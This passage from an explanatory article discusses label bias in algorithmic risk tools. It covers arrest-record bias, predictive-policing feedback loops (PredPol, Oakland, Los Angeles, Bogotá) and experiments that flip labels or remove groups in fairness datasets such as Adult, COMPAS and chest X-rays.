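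The same team, joined by Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla, later combined the two sources in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes* (Fogliato et al., 2023). They first used the survey to estimate the chance that police would hear of a crime, given its type, injuries, weapons, the people involved and other details. They then applied these estimates to police records from 2006 to 2015. If crimes of some kind have a 50% chance of reaching the police, each one in the records represents two actual crimes, and if the chance is 25%, each represents four.

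Police heard of an estimated 44% of violent crimes by white offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders. They made an arrest in 49% of the known crimes with a white offender and 37% of those with a Black offender. Multiplying the two rates implies that about 21% of all violent crimes by white offenders and 17% of those by Black offenders led to an arrest. The standard errors on these overall rates are 7 and 5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

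For robbery, the estimates are 17% for white offenders and 9% for Black offenders. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime, white offenders still had 23% higher odds of arrest for robbery, but the differences for assault and sex offences were close to zero. The race coefficient was again unstable, and for assaults it was near zero with white victims and strongly positive with Black victims, almost the reverse of the pattern in the 2021 study. The later analysis used different records and adjusted for unreported crime, but the disagreement is another reason not to rely on either pattern.

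The method assumes that police record every crime they hear about, and that victims of similar crimes are equally likely to report them in the places each source covers. The survey has little information on location, which matters because cities differ. Both studies also count most Hispanic people as white, and neither can identify wrongful arrests.

So label bias can run in either direction. Marijuana arrest records overstate Black people's use relative to white people's, while robbery arrests probably understate Black offenders' share of robberies. A label such as "any new arrest" combines both biases. Correcting a tool for violent crime on the assumption that arrests always exaggerate Black offending could make its errors worse.

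Arrest records can bias predictions by city and type of crime as well as by race. A tool trained on the pooled records of Memphis and Nashville would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people more common in Memphis, where an assault is half as likely to lead to an arrest as in Nashville. It would also underestimate the risk from people who tend to commit rape, compared with those who commit aggravated assault, because rape so rarely leads to an arrest. Past arrests, which most tools use as a feature, have the same defects.

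### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A developer might try to account for local differences by giving the classifier more information, such as the neighbourhood. With accurate labels and plenty of data, an additional feature should do no harm, because training can give it no weight if it is useless. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an additional feature can do harm when the label is biased.

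Imagine two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. In both, half the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any year and half have a 20% chance. The neighbourhoods differ only in policing. Police catch 75% of offenders in Northside and 25% in Southside. After one year, some residents have an arrest record, and the following year looks like this:

| | People | Share who offend | Share with a new arrest |
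|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, earlier arrest | 375 | 68% | 51% |
| Northside, no earlier arrest | 625 | 39% | 29% |
| Southside, earlier arrest | 125 | 68% | 17% |
| Southside, no earlier arrest | 875 | 47% | 12% |

Among people with no earlier arrest, those in Northside are less likely to offend than those in Southside. Police in Northside catch most offenders, so a clean record there is better evidence of good behaviour. But the classifier learns to predict new arrests, which Northside residents are more likely to have. Given neighbourhood and arrest history, it scores a Northside resident with a clean record at 0.29 and a Southside resident with an earlier arrest at 0.17, although the Southside resident is far more likely to offend.

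Suppose a supervision programme has 1,000 places and fills them with the people who have the highest scores. If the model uses neighbourhood, it selects everyone in Northside, 500 of whom will offend, which is no better than choosing at random. A model that uses only arrest history selects the 500 people with an earlier arrest and, if it breaks ties at random, 500 of the others. About 560 of these 1,000 people will offend. The model that uses neighbourhood predicts arrests better, so a test against recorded labels would favour it even though it selects fewer people who will offend.

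Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlation with the recorded label and its correlation with the true outcome have opposite signs. Let X be the other features, Z the additional one, and Ŷ the score from a model trained on the recorded label with both. Their theorem compares the squared error in predicting the true outcome with and without Z:

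increase in error from adding Z = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

The variance term measures how much Z spreads out the scores of people with the same X, and it can't be negative. The covariance term measures whether Z moves those scores towards the true outcome. If Z moves them away from it, the covariance is negative, so subtracting it adds to the error, and the model is more accurate without Z. The sign rule follows when each unit of Z shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

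Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping a feature, but a feature that moves scores slightly in the right direction can also do harm if it spreads them too far apart. The 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel sets out a simple linear model in which neighbourhood affects both behaviour and arrests. Under their simulation settings, the model's equations imply that the signs are opposite only while the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is below about 0.09, but neighbourhood worsens predictions of behaviour until the correlation reaches about 0.38.

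The rule is hard to apply because one of the two correlations involves the true outcome, which nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem in their own test, which used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest, one using age and the number of earlier arrests, and the other also using whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests. The data did not measure actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated it, with a number ρ setting how much more or less likely people from high-arrest districts were to reoffend than others of the same age and record.

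The model without location was better at ranking people who reoffended above those who did not when ρ was negative, and the model with location was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The ages, records and rearrests were real, but the researchers had to assume the value of ρ. The comparison therefore shows how the choice of features depends on beliefs about crime in heavily policed areas, but it doesn't establish which beliefs are right for that county.

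They also tested the idea on health data that included a measure of the true outcome. They used two models to predict patients' future medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. One model used 128 features describing current health, and the other added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150 features. The model with fewer features found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, at every programme size they tested. The data were a synthetic version of real patient records, built to protect privacy, but here the researchers did not have to invent the relationship between the features and the outcome.

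Dropping a feature does not correct the labels. In the example, the model without the neighbourhood feature still gives the same score to clean records from Northside and Southside, even though a clean record means something different in each neighbourhood.

### Testing a range of assumptions

An analyst who doesn't know how biased the labels are can still check how much bias would overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, propose such a sensitivity analysis for risk tools. The analysis varies the assumed gap between arrests and offences in each group and recalculates the fairness measures. In two criminal justice data sets, they found that even a small bias could call the original conclusions into question.

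Suppose that 5% of the 2,454 white defendants in the Broward County COMPAS data, or 123 people, reoffended without getting caught, that the records for Black defendants are complete, and that police arrested nobody who was innocent. Counting those 123 people as reoffenders lowers the false positive rate for white defendants from 23% to 17% if all of them had medium or high scores, and raises it to 26% if none did. Both rates are well below the 45% for Black defendants.

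The finding of predictive parity is more fragile. With the 123 uncaught reoffenders included, the share of white defendants with medium or high scores who reoffended could be anywhere from 59% (the recorded figure) to 74%, compared with 63% for Black defendants. If uncaught reoffenders had the same mix of scores as caught ones, the figure for white defendants would be 67%, making those scores more reliable for them than for Black defendants instead of slightly less.

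The evidence on violent crime is a reason to test the opposite assumption too. If 5% of Black defendants reoffended without getting caught and the records for white defendants were complete, 63% to 71% of Black defendants with high scores would have reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with high scores. The false positive rate for Black defendants would be between 39% and 50%, still far above the white rate.

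A larger bias would overturn that result as well. Suppose police caught every Black reoffender but only half of the white ones, a twofold difference like the one for marijuana in most counties. The false positive rate for white defendants could then be anything from 0% to 67%. Narrowing this range requires outside evidence about the offences the label covers. Victim surveys provide some for robbery and assault, but "any new arrest" also includes drug offences, for which the bias is probably in the opposite direction.

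## Predictive policing in Oakland: data shaped by the model's own decisions

In place-based predictive policing, the forecasts influence later crime records, whereas the records discussed so far existed before the classifier did. These systems divide a city into small squares and use past crime records to forecast which squares will have the most crime. Police then patrol the squares with the highest forecasts, called hot spots. Any crimes that officers discover there go into the data for the next forecast, but nobody learns what the same officers would have discovered elsewhere. Welfare offices have a similar gap in their data when they learn the truth only about the claimants they investigate.

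Here, a positive is a recorded crime in a square on a given day, and a positive prediction marks the square as a hot spot. This marking can help or harm residents, because patrols may deter burglars but may also lead to more stops and arrests.

### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, a US company that sold predictive policing software, was one of the few vendors to publish its algorithm. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the published version on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm grew out of earthquake models, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. For each square, it calculates:

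predicted crime rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate is μ. Each earlier crime recorded in the square, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes each one triggers. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, not race.

Lum and Isaac estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, roughly in line with population density. Drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents had low incomes and were not white. Those neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

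Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have had police sent to their neighbourhoods at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

These disparities came entirely from the original records, since patrols did not yet affect the data in the simulation. In a second test, Lum and Isaac increased the recorded crimes in each flagged square by 20%, as if the extra officers had found extra offences, and included the additions in later forecasts. The gap in forecast crime between flagged squares and the rest was wider than without the additions.

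One objection to the comparison with drug use is that the estimates place drug users where they live, but people may buy drugs or get arrested elsewhere. Butcher and colleagues' figures on marijuana showed that Black users more often buy in public. HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's research group, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. The group adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, since extra discoveries in flagged squares would make even a representative data set unrepresentative. This is right, but the 20% was an assumption, and the size of the effect in a real city depends on how much crime the patrols discover.

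### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn to explain how the feedback works. Imagine one police officer responsible for two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball means a patrol in A, and a black ball means a patrol in B.
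2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate of the area, written λ_A or λ_B.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets a patrol. Ensign and colleagues want each area to get patrols in proportion to its crime.

If the two crime rates are equal, each area should get half of the patrols. Instead, the share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a Beta(r, b) distribution if the urn starts with r red and b black balls. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so A has only a one-in-five chance of ending up with between 40% and 60% of patrols. If it starts with many balls, the share stays close to its starting value. The Oakland records held 609 incidents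 for the busiest area and 7 for another chosen at random by the researchers. If those two areas had equal crime rates from then on, an urn starting with 609 red and 7 black balls would still send the officer to the first area about 99% of the time, however long the process ran.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that A should get 10/21 of patrols, or 47.6%. If s is the current share of red balls, then:

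red share of new balls = sλ_A / (sλ_A + (1 − s)λ_B)

When s is 50%, 47.6% of new balls are red. As these accumulate, s falls, so police patrol A less and make fewer discoveries there. By the time s reaches 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red. The red share of new balls is always below s, so s keeps falling towards zero.

That result takes a very long time to appear when the gap is so small. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, A will typically still get about 30% of patrols when B has a million crimes on record. The simulations with Oakland data converged much faster. They used larger gaps in crime rates, based on estimated drug use, and gradually discarded old records, as PredPol does. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged to sending every patrol to the busiest area. That area should have received 57% of patrols when paired with the second busiest, and 61% when paired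 with the randomly chosen one.

### Correcting for where police went

Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts discoveries from places that police visit often. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second is the other colour. The chance of adding a red ball on any day is then s × λ_A × (1 − s), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − s) × λ_B × s. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, regardless of the current patrol pattern.

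For example, suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer goes to A on 900 days out of 1,000. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, which leaves nine from each. Reweighting gives the same ratio without discarding any records. Dividing the number of discoveries in each area by the chance of a patrol there gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

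The correction requires knowing each area's patrol probability, and none can be zero, because reweighting cannot recover crimes from an area police never visit. It also assumes that officers who visit an area discover crime at its true rate. If two areas have equal crime but officers detect twice the share of it in A, the corrected urn will settle at two-thirds red. So the method removes the bias caused by where police go, but not the bias in what they notice or record there.

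Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering the discoveries before they entered the training data. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between simulation runs and did not converge to the correct value. With the filter, the share fluctuated considerably around the correct value.

### Adding crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from either area wherever the officer happens to be. In the urn model, these calls add red and black balls every day in proportion to the true crime rates, provided that residents report equally in both areas. If discoveries have weight w_d and reports have weight w_r, with w_d + w_r = 1, the share of red balls settles where

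s = λ_A(w_d s + w_r) / [λ_A(w_d s + w_r) + λ_B(w_d(1 − s) + w_r)]

Solving this equation for two pairs of crime rates gives A's long-run share of patrols:

| Weight of residents' reports | Crime rates: A 10%, B 11% | Crime rates: A 10%, B 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 27% |
| 1 (correct share) | 48% | 33% |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents A from losing all its patrols. But as long as discoveries count at all, A gets less than its correct share, because the officer discovers more crime where patrols are more frequent. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. Using only reports or correcting discoveries for patrol frequency removes the feedback loop, but both remedies rely on crime being reported at equal rates across areas.

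### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) argues that the drug-arrest simulation does not represent normal practice, because most place-based systems use data on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault. Any feedback would then direct police towards places where residents are calling for help.

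They tested for racial bias in arrests with data from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, which ran from November 2011 to January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Each day's boxes came from either PredPol's method or a police analyst, selected at random, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

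The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the boxes they roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes were as follows:

| Division | Analyst days | Algorithm days | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
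|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant.

The trial is evidence that replacing the analysts' maps did not make arrests much more skewed by race. It does not show that arrests were unbiased under either method, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a weak test for a feedback loop because the two methods alternated within the same divisions. Crimes recorded on algorithm days could influence both methods' later maps, so any distortion that built up over months would affect both sides of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues also disclose that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of it, which gave them a financial interest in the result.

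The two sides partly agree about drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the property crimes and methods in the trial, and say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or offences that police have discretion over.

A later experiment in Pittsburgh also found no over-policing of minorities through arrests (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020). Officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot spot patrols, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). So few arrests could hardly start a feedback loop that depends on arrest data. Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the count in a hot spot and send later patrols elsewhere. The urn model omits this effect, as does a recent simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation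 Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which lists the omission as a limitation.

### When victims report unequally

Akpinar and colleagues tested the argument that training on victim reports avoids the problem. PredPol had said it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, so they simulated a system that learned only from crimes reported by victims. Patrols in the simulation had no effect on the data, which ruled out a feedback loop.

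The simulation used a 2014 victim survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the first half of the year, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime. Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of crimes to match these rates, then removed the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data and used it to pick 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

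In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime, the highest rate of any district, but 13% of victims reported it, the lowest rate. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of them reported it. Kennedy therefore had more reported victims, about 36 per 1,000 residents compared with 23 in Usaquén, even though a larger share of Usaquén's residents were victims. The model trained on reported crimes found 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A model trained on all crimes got the numbers about right in every district.

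The amount of crime needed for a square to be flagged as a hot spot also varied. On average, the least dangerous square the model flagged in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, had 2.7 times as much crime as the least dangerous one it flagged in Kennedy. This distortion leaves some high-crime areas with too few patrols, whereas Lum and Isaac were mainly concerned about areas with too many.

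Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares. In Usaquén, each report would count as almost eight crimes, so a square where a few more of the victims than usual called the police could look far more dangerous than its neighbours. Correcting individual squares would require representative surveys in hundreds of tiny areas to estimate each one's reporting rate.

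We cannot infer from the Bogotá results which racial groups such a system would disadvantage in the United States. Akpinar and colleagues cite one US study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. US researchers have also found no consistent link between neighbourhood poverty and reporting.

We can learn more from PredPol's real forecasts about who received the patrols than about whether the forecasts were biased. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that Lum and Isaac had not used any predictions the company had issued to police. Working with Gizmodo, it obtained nearly three years of those predictions from an unprotected server. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) recounts that the software tended to disproportionately target low-income, Black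 and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. That pattern could reflect more crime in those neighbourhoods, more reporting of it, or both.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early standalone predictive policing products are no longer in use. According to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. Oakland's city council also banned it in January 2021, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

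Police still use forecasting, often as one function of a larger system. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports that many early programmes ended or changed, but that predictive analytics are now common in everyday police systems. According to *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), police forces from Argentina to Germany were still buying predictive products in early 2026. Canadian police still use predictive tools without formal, government-led audits, according to *Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026). Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

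PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica, and the R Street Institute says that SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over its clients. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction technology or code. It sells its own patrol-planning product, ResourceRouter, which National Academies workshop slides from 2024 list as still in operation. SoundThinking's *Predictive Policing Alternatives* presents ResourceRouter as a way to avoid the biases of predictive policing, but the product still uses crime records, along with other data, to identify high-risk areas for each shift.

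## Missing people and wrong labels: experiments that add bias on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which offences are missing from police records. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking an existing data set, removing people or changing labels in a known way, and measuring how much worse the trained classifier becomes. In most of these experiments, a positive label stands for something good for the person, such as a high income, a job or a diagnosis that leads to treatment.

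### Why a small share of the data can harm a group

Training minimises total errors, so when two groups need different predictions, the classifier usually makes the one that suits the larger group. Suppose a symptom means an 80% chance of illness in Group 1 and a 40% chance in Group 2, and that 90% of the clinic's patients with the symptom belong to Group 1. If the features do not reveal the group, the classifier has to treat all these patients alike, and it flags them all because 76% of them are ill. In Group 2 this is wrong for 60% of the patients with the symptom, while flagging none of them would be wrong for only 40%. Collecting equal numbers of these patients from each group would not help, because 60% of the combined patients would be ill and the classifier would still flag them all.

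If the features do reveal the group, a flexible classifier can learn a separate rule for Group 2, but it has fewer people to learn from. With 11 Group 2 patients who have the symptom, there is about a 25% chance that most of them are ill, in which case the classifier learns the wrong rule. With 101 such patients, the chance is about 2%.

Neither problem arises when the same rule is best for both groups. If the symptom meant a 70% chance of illness in Group 2, the best prediction would be the same as in Group 1, and a classifier trained only on Group 1 would make that prediction. The groups' risks can differ, as long as they fall on the same side of the threshold.

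Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

error rate = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that the best possible rule would still make with the available features. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises when a typical trained classifier departs from that best rule, and it is unrelated to label bias. Variance is the error that arises because the classifier depends on the particular sample it was trained on. (The full formula also weights the terms, because an unstable classifier is sometimes right by chance where the typical one is wrong.) The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

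For Group 2 patients with the symptom, the noise is 40%. Using a single rule for everyone adds 20 percentage points of error through bias. A separate rule learned from 11 patients adds about 5 points through variance, because a quarter of samples lead to the wrong rule. With 101 patients, the variance adds only 0.4 points. More patients cannot bring the error below 40% or close the gap with Group 1, where the noise is 20%. Either improvement would require a new feature, such as a better test.

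Chen and colleagues tested this on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, by predicting whether people earned over $50,000 a year. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curve to unlimited data left a gap of about 0.04.

Their other main test used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients. A group's share of the data was a poor guide to how accurate the predictions were for that group. White patients made up 71% of the data and Hispanic patients 3%, but the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients. In preliminary tests, training a separate classifier for each group made predictions worse, because each classifier could not learn from the other groups' data.

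### Removing people and flipping labels

Chen and colleagues took the labels as correct and varied the size of the whole training set. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) varied how many members of one group were included and how accurately they were labelled. They used seven data sets for eight tasks, using Adult twice to compare groups by sex and by marital status. They split each data set at random, added bias only to the part used for training and tuning, and tested the classifier on unaltered data. They created under-representation by removing a random share of the historically disadvantaged group, and label bias by changing a share of that group's positive labels to negative.

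The table gives the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original data.

| Task | Original data | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex (Adult) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* |
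| High income, by marital status (Adult) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* |
| No reoffending, by race (COMPAS) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low violent crime in a community, by race (Crime) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* |
| Employment, by race (Folktables) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Good credit, by age (German) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
| Disease on chest X-ray, by sex (NIH) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* |
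| Skin tumour, by skin type (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* |

Removing 80% of the women from Adult cut their share of the training data from 32% to about 9%, but the classifier still recognised 53% of high-earning women. Removing all the women reduced this rate to 41%. Flipping the labels of just 20% of high-earning women had about the same effect as removing all women, reducing the rate to 40%, and flipping all of their labels reduced it to 5%. The rate for high-earning men stayed between 60% and 62% throughout.

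On the chest X-rays, leaving all women out of the training data reduced the true positive rate for women from 44% to 39%. Changing all their positive labels to negative reduced it to 3%, compared with 52% for men.

Leaving unmarried people out of the training data narrowed the income gap by marital status. Only 7% of unmarried people in the full data have high incomes, so features that suggest someone is unmarried count heavily against them. A classifier trained only on married people presumably learns less of that pattern.

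Wrong labels do more harm than missing people because they change the relationship between features and outcome in the data. If people go missing at random, those who remain still show the original relationship. Flipping 20% of a group's positive labels to negative amounts to a detection rate of 0.8. If the features reveal the group, a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 will then predict positive for its members only when their true probability is above 0.625.

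This result does not cover every kind of under-representation, because Ceccon and colleagues removed positives and negatives alike. If half of a group's positives went missing and all its negatives stayed, a person with a true probability of 0.6 would score about 0.43. This lowers scores much as wrong labels do, and Blum and Stangl's model, covered later, includes such missing positives. The test data were also "unbiased" only in the sense that the experimenters had added no bias to them. In COMPAS, for example, the original labels are arrests, so they have all the faults of arrest records.

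### Proxy features and a misleading gap

Ceccon and colleagues found that flipping labels in COMPAS and Folktables did not significantly change the gap, however many they flipped. These are also the data sets in which group membership is hardest to predict from the features. They measured this by training a model to predict each person's group and calculating its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.69 for COMPAS and 0.68 for Folktables, but 0.93 for sex in Adult and above 0.99 for sex in the X-rays.

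Suppose two equally large groups have the same features, 70% of each group are positives, and someone relabels all of Group 2's positives as negatives. If other features reveal the group, people in Group 1 score 0.7 and people in Group 2 score 0, so only Group 2 loses. If nothing reveals the group, everyone scores 0.35, so both groups lose and the gap in true positive rates is zero.

Something similar happened on COMPAS, where a positive is a defendant who does not reoffend. After Ceccon and colleagues relabeled all the positives among Black defendants as negatives, the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap only narrowed from 17 to 15 percentage points, but the classifier now wrongly predicted reoffending for most people in both groups who did not reoffend. With a support vector classifier, both rates fell to zero, which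 satisfies equal opportunity because the rates are equal.

Removing proxy features can narrow a gap without helping the group that was behind. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the Adult features most closely related to sex, one at a time, flipped labels had less effect on the gap. Some of that improvement could come from spreading the harm to men.

### Is it better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues also argue that even mild label bias can make it better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training altogether. In six of the eight tasks, the gap was smaller when the group was absent than when it was included with 20% of its positive labels flipped to negative.

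The evidence for this is weak. In seven of the tasks, the difference was no larger than one standard deviation across runs. For sex in Adult it was 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and for Crime it was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Averaging ten runs makes small differences easier to detect, so some of these may be real. But their direction is also doubtful. Ceccon and colleagues report that including the group gave a slightly smaller gap on COMPAS and the X-rays, but the gaps they list for the separate conditions show the opposite.

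Marital status is the exception, with a difference of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.06. But leaving out unmarried people narrowed that gap by 0.07 even with the original labels, so label bias accounts for only about half of the advantage.

In one case, COMPAS, the true positive rates provide a better argument for omission. Leaving Black defendants out of the training data, rather than including them with 20% of their positives flipped, gave a true positive rate of 72% instead of 55% for Black defendants and 88% instead of 76% for white defendants. But the average of the true positive and true negative rates was about the same (67% and 68%), so the classifier trained without Black defendants was more lenient with both groups but no better at predicting who would reoffend. A court could get a similar effect by changing the threshold, without discarding anyone's data.

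### Image studies in which representation mattered

Studies of images are the best-known evidence that under-representation is harmful. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

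Poor photographs do not seem to explain the difference. The photographs of South African members were consistent in pose and lighting, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two public sets of face images that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, so a shortage of darker faces in training is a plausible cause. But the companies did not disclose their training data, and the study could not vary it.

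In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on NIH chest X-rays, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. Every training set had 48,568 images, and the male and female sets had equal numbers of cases of each disease. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks an image with the disease above one without it. Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with balanced data. For each sex, balanced data worked about as well as training on that sex alone.

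Ceccon and colleagues also found, in their X-ray experiment, that predictions for women were worse when the training data left women out. Men's and women's chests look different in an X-ray, so a rule learned from one sex may not transfer fully to the other, whereas in many of the tabular data sets one rule apparently serves both groups well enough. Larrazabal and colleagues also used a different design. They replaced images of one sex with images of the other, while Ceccon and colleagues removed people and kept all the data on the advantaged group.

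However, balancing the data does not always close the gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the X-ray experiment with one image per patient on the NIH data and on CheXpert, another large collection. The proportion of men and women in the training data mattered for some diseases. But for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), networks did better on men in the NIH data even after training only on women, and in CheXpert the pattern was reversed. Cropping the images to exclude the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not remove the gaps. A fixed difference between male and female bodies is unlikely to explain a gap that favours men in one collection and women in the other.

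Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. Software had produced the labels from radiologists' written reports, and could misread "no change from previous" as "no disease". Performance improved considerably when Weng and colleagues chose an image labelled as diseased for each patient who had one, which suggests that many images labelled "no finding" did show disease.

The choice of measure also matters. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and does not depend on a threshold, while a true positive rate depends on where the threshold is set. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals that recorded patients' race. None had a significant racial difference in AUC in either hospital. But at a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models in one hospital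 and 54 in the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the disease.

The same pattern appeared in other models whose image-processing networks were trained on racially balanced data. If a model ranks patients equally well in each group, adjusting the threshold may help more than collecting extra images. But Lotfinia and colleagues counted a disease as absent when the record did not mention it, so some apparent false alarms could be cases that doctors missed.

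### Can the data reveal their own label bias?

In these experiments, the researchers knew which labels they had changed. A developer who has only the damaged data needs a way to find the errors. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure based on AUC. Let AUC₁ be the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive in Group 1 above a random negative in Group 1, and let AUC₁₂ be the chance that it ranks a random positive in Group 1 above a random negative in Group 2. Then:

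separation difference = ½ [(AUC₁₂ − AUC₂₁) + (AUC₁ − AUC₂)]

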